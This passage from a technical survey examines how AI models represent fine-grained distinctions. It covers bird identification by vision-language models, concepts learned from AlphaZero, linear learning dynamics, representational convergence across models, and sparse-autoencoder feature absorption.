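Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, found a similar decline when models could choose from a few options. The open model InternVL3 picked the right class for 99.8 per cent of bird photographs and the right genus for 90.8 per cent. When all the options were species of the same genus, such as two kinds of albatross, it was right 61.2 per cent of the time. Models did better on some other narrow categories. Qwen2.5-VL, also an open model, chose the right dog breed 96.7 per cent of the time and the right type of aircraft 94.8 per cent. Fine distinctions therefore vary widely in difficulty, even for the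 same kind of model.

Larger commercial models also did badly when they had no options to choose from. Lawrence and colleagues showed models photographs of 3,442 bird species and asked, "What is the species of this bird?" GPT-5 got the species right for 10.4 per cent of the photographs and the genus right for 45.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.7 per cent for species and 52.8 per cent for genus. Both models are now out of date. The test was also harder than ordinary birdwatching, because birdwatchers know where they are and the models weren't told the location. When the researchers ruled out species unlikely to occur there, every model they tried did much better.

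### Vision, missing names or the question?

A model can fail to name an albatross because it doesn't detect the relevant detail, doesn't connect that detail with a name, or misinterprets the question. To separate seeing from naming, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses only the model's embeddings. *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probes identified birds and plants better than the model's own answers did. They worked about as well on embeddings from the model's last layer as on those from its image encoder, the part that first processes the picture, so the visual information was still present in the last layer.

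Tan and colleagues then replaced each photograph with the organism's name and asked for its broader categories. The language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B got every level right for only 64 per cent of the birds, so its taxonomic knowledge was weak even in text. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 99 per cent with names but 82 per cent with photographs, so most of its mistakes on the photographs must have a cause other than missing taxonomic knowledge.

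Yu and colleagues found an even larger gap with remote-sensing images. A probe on the embeddings of LLaVA, an open model, identified 95 per cent of them, but LLaVA chose the right name only 60 per cent of the time. They think vision is a bigger problem for ordinary photographs of dogs and aircraft, because probes did worse on them. With aircraft, for example, a probe on Qwen2.5-VL's embeddings scored 62 per cent, far below the model's score of 95 per cent. But the probe had to choose among all the types of aircraft in the dataset, while the model had only a few options, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the model can see.

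Models also lose information when their makers connect vision to language. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) used five-option questions about pets, flowers, food and ImageNet's categories. Molmo, from the family that Sawyer and colleagues tested, scored 68.4 per cent, but its image encoder alone scored 86.7 per cent. In experiments with other models, a better encoder raised scores by 4.5 points if the researchers first trained the connection between the encoder and the language model. Training the language model on captions at that stage, instead of leaving it fixed, added 5.5 points.

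Further training also helps models, as it would help a novice. LLaVA's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about birds ranged from about 30 per cent for some species to almost 90 per cent for others. Yu and colleagues then trained it further on data in which every species appeared equally often, and it did well on all of them. It had apparently struggled with some species because they were unfamiliar, not because it was unable to learn to tell them apart.

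Models' scores also depend on the form of the question. The 18 models in the study by Rayeed and colleagues gave the right common name 3.9 per cent of the time when given no options and 64.5 per cent when given four. The researchers infer that models recognize names they can't recall. That probably explains part of the gap, but the wrong options came from anywhere in the same taxonomic class, so a model choosing between a snowy owl, a gull, a wren and a duck only has to recognize an owl. The models also gave the right scientific name about three times as often as the right common name. A species often has several common names, so the scoring may have rejected some reasonable answers.

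In tests by Tan and colleagues, rewording the questions or even adding the whole bird taxonomy made little difference. But when Yu and colleagues added a misleading remark that the bird "seems to be" a particular species, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71 to 29 per cent, well below chance. In these cases the model's answers followed the text rather than the picture.

Models also differ from both novices and experts in what they do when they don't know the species. Lawrence and colleagues included 3,253 photographs that don't settle the species, for example because the bird is partly hidden or can only be identified by its song. An expert would say that the photograph isn't enough to identify the bird. The vision-language models did no better than chance at separating these photographs from the answerable ones, and how often a model declined to answer varied from 3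 to 23 per cent between equivalent wordings of the instructions. Most novices would give a broader answer, such as "some kind of sparrow", but *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) found that small models sometimes confidently name species that don't exist.

### Concepts that chess grandmasters lacked

In chess, some programs have concepts that the best human players don't. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the program's network, which fits the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero doesn't share with people.

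They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones that it had considered. Each position produces a list of numbers z inside the network. For each concept, the researchers looked for another list, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the weaker one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which keeps most entries at or near zero.

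This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because positions from human games could account for them as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

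Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, looked for the best move in positions illustrating 13 of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. Together they matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One grandmaster went from 0 to 5 out of 12, while the one with the best initial score went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

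In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The resulting positions differ only in that pawn, but its move weakens Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster had missed this fine distinction.

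The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. A second group studying AlphaZero's solutions to random positions could have ruled this out, but the researchers made that comparison only with the weaker program, which learned more from the selected positions than from random ones. Many of the ideas also combine familiar principles in unfamiliar situations, so AlphaZero may differ from experts more in when it applies a concept than in which concepts it has.

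In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that another strong chess network becomes "alien" in its later layers. Their probes detected human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deep ones. This is weaker evidence than Schut and colleagues' that a network divides the game differently from people. Late layers may simply drop information that the network no longer needs to choose its move, whereas people could apparently learn something from what Schut and colleagues found.

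### Whose distinctions should count?

The right answer for an ImageNet photograph can depend on who labels it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for some pairs of categories, annotators consistently accepted both labels for images of either one. By their standard, a model gains nothing by separating the two categories. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) used 20 wildlife experts, including two primate researchers and a zoo keeper for the primates. They checked the photographs' labels and judged whether each category clearly defined a species or group of species, so an expert could reject a category that a model had learned perfectly. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) took a middle course and trained seven non-experts, who prepared for each category before labelling it.

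Lay people are the right standard for what an ordinary word means, as the Supreme Court assumed when it called tomatoes vegetables, but a poor one for whether a mushroom is safe. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a blind person who asks a model about a mushroom that could be an edible button mushroom or a deadly destroying angel. The model should answer as an expert would, even if most people couldn't tell the two apart.

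People sometimes notice distinctions that others overlook because those distinctions affect them. Many visitors would call a building accessible if it had one low step at the door, but a wheelchair user might be unable to get in. A model that agreed with the average visitor would score well but fail the wheelchair user, who most needs the answer. Researchers who test concepts like "accessible" should therefore ask the people affected which differences matter, and report the model's agreement with them separately.

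We can defer to experts about mushrooms because it is a fact that some are poisonous and others aren't, and grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero because chess games have winners. No comparable fact or result settles where misleading ends and lying begins. A philosopher may have thought about the distinction more carefully than most people, but the judgment of non-experts, such as the colleague who missed Thursday's meeting, also counts.

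## Why would a network learn coarse distinctions first, and does scale close the gap?

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as telling animals from plants, before narrower ones, such as telling canaries from robins. Simulated neural networks learn in the same order. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out why in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Their theory gives a reason to expect premise 1 to hold for a partly trained network. It also suggests that more training and data should narrow the gap, which raises the question of whether larger models agree with people on fine distinctions.

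### How a distinction grows during training

Saxe and colleagues studied a simple network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as flying. The network is linear, so each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. With one hidden layer, its prediction for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. After each example, it adjusts both tables slightly to reduce its error. A network with a single table could make the same predictions, but the extra layer changes the order in which the network learns.

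The researchers took the correlations between items and properties in the training data and split them into separate patterns, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. Each pattern links a contrast among items with a contrast among properties. For example, one pattern might set canary and salmon against oak and rose, and moving against having roots. Its strength, s, measures how much of the training data it accounts for. If the weights start out very small, the network learns each pattern separately. The learned size of a pattern, a, starts at a₀ and grows over time t like this:

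a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The constant τ sets the time scale and is larger when the network learns more slowly. Because a grows at a rate of 2a(s − a)/τ, it follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while it is tiny, then faster, then slowly again as it approaches s. The slow start comes from having two layers, because each layer learns a distinction slowly when the other barely represents it.

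A pattern reaches half its final size at t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1). Suppose a₀ is 0.001, a coarse distinction has a strength of 3 and a fine one has a strength of 1. The coarse distinction is half learned at about 1.3τ and the fine one at about 3.5τ. The table shows how much of each the network has learned at different times:

| Approximate time | Coarse distinction (s = 3) | Fine distinction (s = 1) |
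|---|---|---|
| 1.33τ | 50% | 1% |
| 2.10τ | 99% | 6% |
| 3.45τ | 100% | 50% |
| 5.75τ | 100% | 99% |

At 2.1τ, the network has almost completely learned the coarse distinction and barely begun to learn the fine one. A network with a single table of weights would have half learned both at about 0.7τ.

The network also makes temporary mistakes. In one example, it learns what separates animals from plants before it learns what separates birds from fish. Because one of the two animals in its data can fly, its estimate that the other, a salmon, can fly rises at first, then falls as it learns the finer distinction. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children who believe that worms have bones, though nobody has taught them that.

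### Why broad distinctions are stronger

Suppose the data contain a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals share four properties that the plants lack, the plants share four that the animals lack, and each item has one property of its own. The pattern that separates animals from plants is then three times as strong as the one that separates the canary from the salmon, the same ratio as in the table. The broad pattern is stronger because all four items and all twelve properties contribute to it, while only two items and two properties contribute to the fine one.

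Giving each item more properties of its own would narrow this gap but never reverse it, because those properties also help tell animals from plants. Category utility, by contrast, can become highest at the subordinate level.

Saxe and colleagues found that broader distinctions are always stronger than finer ones in a simple hierarchy, where items are more alike the more recently they branched apart. But when the basic-level categories within a broader category tend to have opposite properties, the distinctions between them can be the strongest, and the network then learns those first. The researchers suggest this as one possible source of people's preference for the basic level.

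Whether a network learns broad distinctions first also depends on its training task. In the four-item example, if the network has to predict only a separate label for each item, with no shared properties, the broad and fine patterns have equal strength, so nothing in the targets makes the network learn the broad one first. This is consistent with the weak performance of ImageNet classifiers on coarse triplets.

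A pattern's strength measures how widely properties vary together in the data, not how important the pattern is. The one feature that separates an edible mushroom from a poisonous lookalike may form a very weak pattern.

### When late becomes never

In the formula, every pattern eventually reaches its full size, so the network learns even weak distinctions if training lasts long enough. With the same starting value, it takes about 23τ to learn half of a distinction with a strength of 0.1. If training stops at 10τ, the network has learned 7 per cent of it.

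Rare data can stop a network from learning a category at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category made up of K_o items that tend to share K_f features, hidden among N_o items and N_f features in total. A feature of the category occurs in its members with probability p, and features occur elsewhere with a lower probability q. How well the network learns the category depends on its coherence:

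C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

If C is 1 or less, the network can't separate the category from the noise. Suppose the part in square brackets is 1 and the data have 1,000 items and 1,600 features. A category of 40 items that share 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it to some extent. With 30 items instead of 40, the coherence is 0.95 and the network doesn't learn the category. Doubling the whole dataset, including the items in the category, would raise the coherence to 1.34. More data can make a rare category learnable if they include more examples of it. This may be why balanced training data fixed LLaVA's trouble with some bird species.

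Compression may also make networks lose fine distinctions. If a network's hidden layer has fewer units than the data have patterns, the network can't store them all. A linear network makes the smallest total error by keeping the strongest patterns and dropping the weakest, which in a simple hierarchy are the fine ones. This argument links compression to the loss of fine distinctions better than Shani and colleagues' efficiency scores do. It also implies that a wider network should lose fewer fine distinctions.

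The theory describes linear networks, but the networks people use are nonlinear. It also assumes that the inputs are almost uncorrelated, whereas photographs of a beagle and a foxhound have much in common. Still, Saxe and colleagues point to an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that learned in the predicted order. It separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

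Saxe has since helped to extend this line of theory. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, asked whether a network represents a distinction in the same way in different contexts. For example, the step from "queen" to "king" might run parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". In their model, items have a shape and a colour. They took the direction from circles to squares among red items and again among blue items, then measured the cosine similarity α of the two directions, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. At the end of training,

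α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

In the inputs, part of the difference between squares and circles depends on colour, and part is the same for both colours. ν_x measures the size of the first part relative to the second, and ν_y measures the same thing in the targets the network learns to predict. If both are 0.25, α ends at 0.6, and further training won't raise it. If shape makes the same difference to the targets whatever the colour, ν_y is 0 and the directions end up parallel.

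A network could therefore learn a distinction in one context and carry it over badly to another, however long it trains. Yang and colleagues also analysed nonlinear networks and found that with ReLU, a very common nonlinearity, the outcome depended more on the inputs and less on the targets. But their theory covers only two yes-or-no concepts, so it can't predict how a network will learn a whole taxonomy.

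### Do larger models converge?

If fine distinctions are learned late because they are weak or rare, larger models with more data should learn more of them. These models might also become more alike, since they would all be learning the same patterns. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. This resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns agreement among networks, and the representation they share may differ from the one people use.

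The main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, Huh and colleagues found the ten other images with the closest embeddings in a vision model. They then found the ten other captions closest to that image's caption in a language model. If three of the ten captions belonged to three of the ten images, the score for that item was 0.3. The average over all items, called the mutual nearest-neighbour score, is 1 if the two sets of neighbours always match and about 0.01 if they are chosen at random. More capable language models had higher scores when paired with vision models.

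Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that 1,024 items were too few to test fine agreement. A pool that small may contain only a few dogs besides the beagle in a given picture, so both models will pick those as the closest matches. A pool of millions contains thousands of beagles, and the models have to choose among them. The vision model might pick beagles in the same pose, while the language model picks captions that mention the same breed.

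The researchers kept the original 1,024 items as queries and looked for neighbours in larger pools. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original pool to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. With only one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the remaining matches in the large pools were near-duplicates they had failed to remove.

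One objection is that a fixed k makes the test harder as the pool grows. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of each pool, the score stayed stable. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) concluded from a mathematical analysis that the score falls as the pool grows at least partly because the models are being tested at a finer scale.

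Koepke and colleagues accept that larger pools make the test finer, which is why their argument uses them. To rule out the possibility that any two models would fail the finer test, they also ran it on pairs of models that take the same kind of input. As the pool grew to a million items, the single nearest neighbour still matched 59 to 62 per cent of the time for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and 35 to 45 per cent of the time for two sizes of DINOv2. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which come from different families, agreed less, but their agreement held up much better than that of the image–text pairs. Models can therefore agree on very close neighbours in a large pool, though vision and language models mostly don't.

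This could be because captions leave out so much. The caption "a beagle" leaves out how the dog is sitting, for example. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having a Gemini model write a description of about 500 words for each of the million images. Agreement was higher at every pool size, but it still fell as the pool grew. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, longer descriptions stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

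The ImageNet test compared coarse and fine agreement more directly, but its results are less clear. Koepke and colleagues averaged the embeddings in each of the 1,000 classes and used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between classes. The correlation between the vision and language models was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. Within single classes, image–text agreement was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between vision models. Relative to agreement between vision models, the vision and language models therefore agreed about as well within classes as between them.

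Agreement was lowest, at 51 to 58 per cent of the ceiling, when the researchers compared all pairs of individual photographs. They also reduced each model's embeddings to the few dimensions with the most variation. Agreement peaked at 0.75 with three dimensions and fell to 0.55 with all dimensions. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models lost almost no agreement when the researchers restored the weaker dimensions. This fits the idea that networks share the strongest patterns in their data and differ on weaker ones, although the weaker dimensions don't correspond neatly to distinctions within a class.

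### Which kind of agreement grows with capability?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. Gröger and colleagues argue that models increasingly agree about which items are close neighbours, but that their overall structure shows little sign of converging.

Gröger and colleagues began with two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. Embeddings with more dimensions produce higher chance scores on some measures. Models with more layers also have more chances of a high score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for both, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, then repeated the whole search for the best match many times. They set the new zero at the score that only about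 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. If that threshold is 0.2, a raw score of 0.36 is corrected to (0.36 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of overall structure, compares all the similarities among items at once. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

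The conflict with Koepke and colleagues is mostly about terminology. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours in a pool of 1,024, which is the nearest 1 per cent, and Koepke and colleagues count that as coarse. Neither study found growing agreement on very close neighbours. When Koepke and colleagues looked for ten neighbours among a million items, more capable language models no longer agreed better with DINOv2, but the trend returned when they used the nearest 1 per cent instead.

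Later work casts doubt on the other half of the Aristotelian hypothesis, that overall structure doesn't converge. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale. The nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are related, while centred kernel alignment also depends on how similar they are. They built a measure of overall structure that doesn't compare distances. It links each model's items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. This score also rose with capability. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match closely, agreement fell to about 5 per cent of its former level, and the rise flattened.

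However, Shi and colleagues showed that the shortest network always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of those that vision and language models shared, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. They also found that the correction for chance can subtract more from larger models than from smaller ones, enough to reverse a trend. For the first LLaMA family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and agreement into −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the correction did not reverse the trend. It is therefore still unclear whether overall structure converges.

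The trend for neighbours may also depend on the test material. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with DINOv2. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues if the captions are good. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often uninformative. It was 0.66 for careful descriptions written by people, and still 0.59 after the researchers shortened them to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics had no significant link with agreement. But Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result concerns coarse agreement. Even on this measure, the best pairs of separately trained vision and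 language models scored a little above 0.3, while models with the same kind of input scored about 0.5.

### Language models compared with one another

Images and text differ so much that disagreement between image models and text models may reveal little about fine distinctions in general. Comparing language models with one another avoids this problem. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 of them, from BERT-like systems to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It uses a version of representational similarity analysis that gives more weight to pairs of sentences with similar embeddings.

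The average correlation between the models' distances was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences from the web, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Some of this fall is probably statistical, because the distances among close neighbours are all small and slight differences between models can change their order. The study does not include an estimate of the highest correlation that could be expected at each scale, so it is unclear how much of the fall this explains.

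The result changed when Wu and Khosla grouped the sentences by what they had in common instead of by their embeddings. The models' correlation was 0.48 across varied sentences, 0.50 within groups of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, and 0.44 within groups that described the same situation with different people or things. It was clearly lower, at 0.33, only within groups that shared a grammatical form. This is evidence against a general fall in agreement on finer distinctions, and it shows that the answer depends on how researchers define "fine".

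Wu and Khosla also tested which differences in meaning the agreement depended on. They gave one model the original sentences and another model altered versions. Changes such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle" cut the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what, as in changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference. The models' agreement on such sentences therefore depends largely on the words they contain and very little on who did what to whom. The models may still be able to tell the two sentences apart, because a small part of an embedding could record who advised whom and have little effect on the overall distances.

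### Convergence on what?

These studies compare models only with other models, not with people judging the same items. If two language models have the same neighbours for a sentence, they may both have learned a human distinction, or they may share a quirk of the web text they were both trained on. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because it need not mean that one model lacks a human concept. Two people who both know what a beagle is might choose different neighbours for a photograph of a beagle if one has seen the photograph and the other has only read its caption.

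The results covered earlier are mixed on whether scale brings models closer to people. Larger models of BERT's generation mostly matched human typicality ratings better than smaller ones did, but GPT-5.4 matched people's similarity judgments less well than some weaker open models did.

In Levels, the three classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels agreed with people less the larger they were, on both coarse and fine triplets. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a larger network doesn't always agree with people more.

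## Can fine distinctions be read from inside a model?

A model can represent a distinction, such as who advised whom, that doesn't show up in the distances between embeddings. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally. They look for such distinctions directly in a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes an input.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

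The simplest tool is a linear probe. To build one for "beagle", you collect activations from inputs with and without beagles and fit a weight to each number in the activations. The probe then calculates

w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If the result is above zero, the probe classifies the input as containing a beagle. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Many researchers think models represent most concepts as directions of this kind, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis.

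A probe finds only the distinctions that somebody thought to label, and it may find information that the model doesn't use. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, measured both what they could read from four open models and what affected the models' answers. They looked for directions that represent a broader category, such as the country a city belongs to. To test whether these directions mattered, they took the activations for "Paris", subtracted the direction for "part of France" and added the one for "part of Germany". The test succeeded if the model then rated Germany as more probable than France. Their results for living things were these:

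| Model | Correct category read from activations | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

In Qwen3 14B, the categories were easy to read, but changing them rarely changed the answer. The model may not use this information, or it may use a different direction from the one identified.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a small network that learns to break activations down into a large "dictionary" of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. It works in two steps:

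f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f contains the activity of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations as â by adding up the directions of the active features. Training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i

The reconstruction term, ‖a − â‖², penalizes differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity term, λ Σ f_i, penalizes feature activity, so a larger λ produces fewer active features. Some designs limit the number of active features directly. After training, researchers name the features, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

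### How a general feature gets holes

The level of detail in a dictionary depends partly on its size. A small autoencoder may have one feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the features in the larger dictionary represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as before, but more sparsely. A dictionary that has a "dog" feature but no "beagle" feature may therefore just be too small, and one that has features for many breeds but none for dogs in general may be too large.

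Feature splitting is fairly harmless if you can find all the pieces. Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature seems to track a concept but doesn't activate on some examples of it, because a more specific feature activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that the sparsity term favors absorption whenever one concept always comes with another.

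Suppose 25 per cent of inputs contain a dog and 5 per cent contain a beagle. The model represents "dog" as a direction d and "beagle" as a direction b, which are at right angles and each have length 1. A beagle is also a dog, so its activations are d + b, while those for any other dog are d.

An autoencoder could learn one feature for d and another for b. Both are then active for a beagle. But it could also learn a "beagle" feature that adds back d + b by itself, and change the "dog" feature so that it detects d − b. For a beagle, the "dog" feature's activity is (d − b) · (d + b) = 1 − 1 = 0. For another dog it is (d − b) · d = 1. Both solutions rebuild every input perfectly, but the merged one needs less activity:

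| Input | Share of inputs | Total activity, separate features | Total activity, merged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Other dog | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| No dog | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Training therefore favours the merged solution, in which the "dog" feature means "dog, but not beagle". Many autoencoders fix the length of the direction that each feature adds back. The merged feature then needs an activity of about 1.41 for a beagle, which is still less than 2. Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the merged solution. When the same concepts occurred independently, it recovered each perfectly.

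They also found partial absorption. If the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general feature still activated when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. This could mislead anyone who uses a feature's activity to measure typicality. Beagles, for example, would look like poor examples of dogs only because they have their own feature.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using spelling, where the right answer is always known. They tested autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained on its model Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each. Linear probes identified words' first letters better than the best features of any autoencoder they tested. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short", where a feature for "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's direction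 contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount.

The researchers then switched off the "short" feature, which greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction before switching the feature off, there was no longer a significant effect. So the model had the information that "short" starts with S, but the autoencoder had unexpectedly put it in the "short" feature.

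Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds that other people had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because they counted a case only if the general feature did not activate at all and a single other feature had clearly replaced it.

The sparsity term can also make specific features disappear. In *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the example is a family of concepts such as fruit, with k members present at once. Here each active feature costs λ, however active it is. Separate features for apple, banana and pear cost kλ. A single feature for the whole family costs only λ, but it leaves out what distinguishes the fruits. If each fruit differs from the shared direction by α, the reconstruction error is kα². The single feature is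 therefore cheaper when

λ > α² × k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and an α of 1, this happens once λ exceeds 1.5. If the fruits are more alike and α is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.375. The formula predicted the switch to within 15 per cent in all 30 artificial settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. Autoencoders are therefore most likely to lose the distinctions between very similar concepts, even if the model represents those distinctions clearly.

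### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed an autoencoder to reduce absorption and named it after Matryoshka dolls, because it contains several dictionaries nested inside one another. The smallest dictionary has to rebuild the activations by itself, the next one has to do so using the smallest one's features and some new ones, and so on. Training adds up the errors:

Σ_m ‖a − â_m‖²

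where â_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. In their main experiment, m was 2,048 for the smallest dictionary and 65,536 for the largest. A general "dog" feature in the smallest dictionary can't leave beagles to a later feature, because the smallest dictionary has to rebuild them without it.

This worked well on the spelling test. With an average of 40 active features, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. It needed one feature per first letter, while the standard design spread the information over three. But it explained slightly less of the variation in the model's activations (70 per cent instead of 72) and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

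Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had a general feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, the general feature no longer responded to "Lily", because that name had its own feature. A nested autoencoder with 25,000 features had separate features for both names, and its general feature still responded to them.

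First letters and girls' names are much simpler than a taxonomy of animals. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six sparse autoencoder designs on activations from three image encoders. They linked a specific feature to a general one if the general feature was usually active whenever the specific one was. Most of the resulting hierarchies had only two levels, which would be enough for "animal" and "dog" but not "beagle" as well. General features in the nested designs less often failed to activate when they should have, but they still tended to be weaker when specific features were strong.

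One design had a hierarchy built in, but its "specific" features were often more general than the features above them. The differences between designs were similar on all three encoders, which suggests that the problem lies mainly in how researchers train autoencoders rather than in the models they study. Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same features reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

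### The geometry of animals, mammals and dogs

Some researchers instead ask how a model would have to arrange nested concepts for each to work independently. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where it compares its final activations with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the word. If you push the activations towards "animal", all animal words should become more probable, but mammals shouldn't gain on birds. Park and colleagues show that this requires

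v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

where v_animal and v_mammal are the vectors for the two concepts. In other words, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to "animal". For example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain the whole "animal" vector, so they are similar, with a cosine of 0.8. "Dog" would add a further step at right angles to those before it.

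The test used Gemma 2B and 593 noun categories from WordNet. Each category's vector was estimated from 70 per cent of its words. The remaining words scored close to 1 on their category's vector on average, and random words scored close to 0. As predicted, the difference between the vectors of a broader category and a narrower one within it was nearly at right angles to the broader category's vector.

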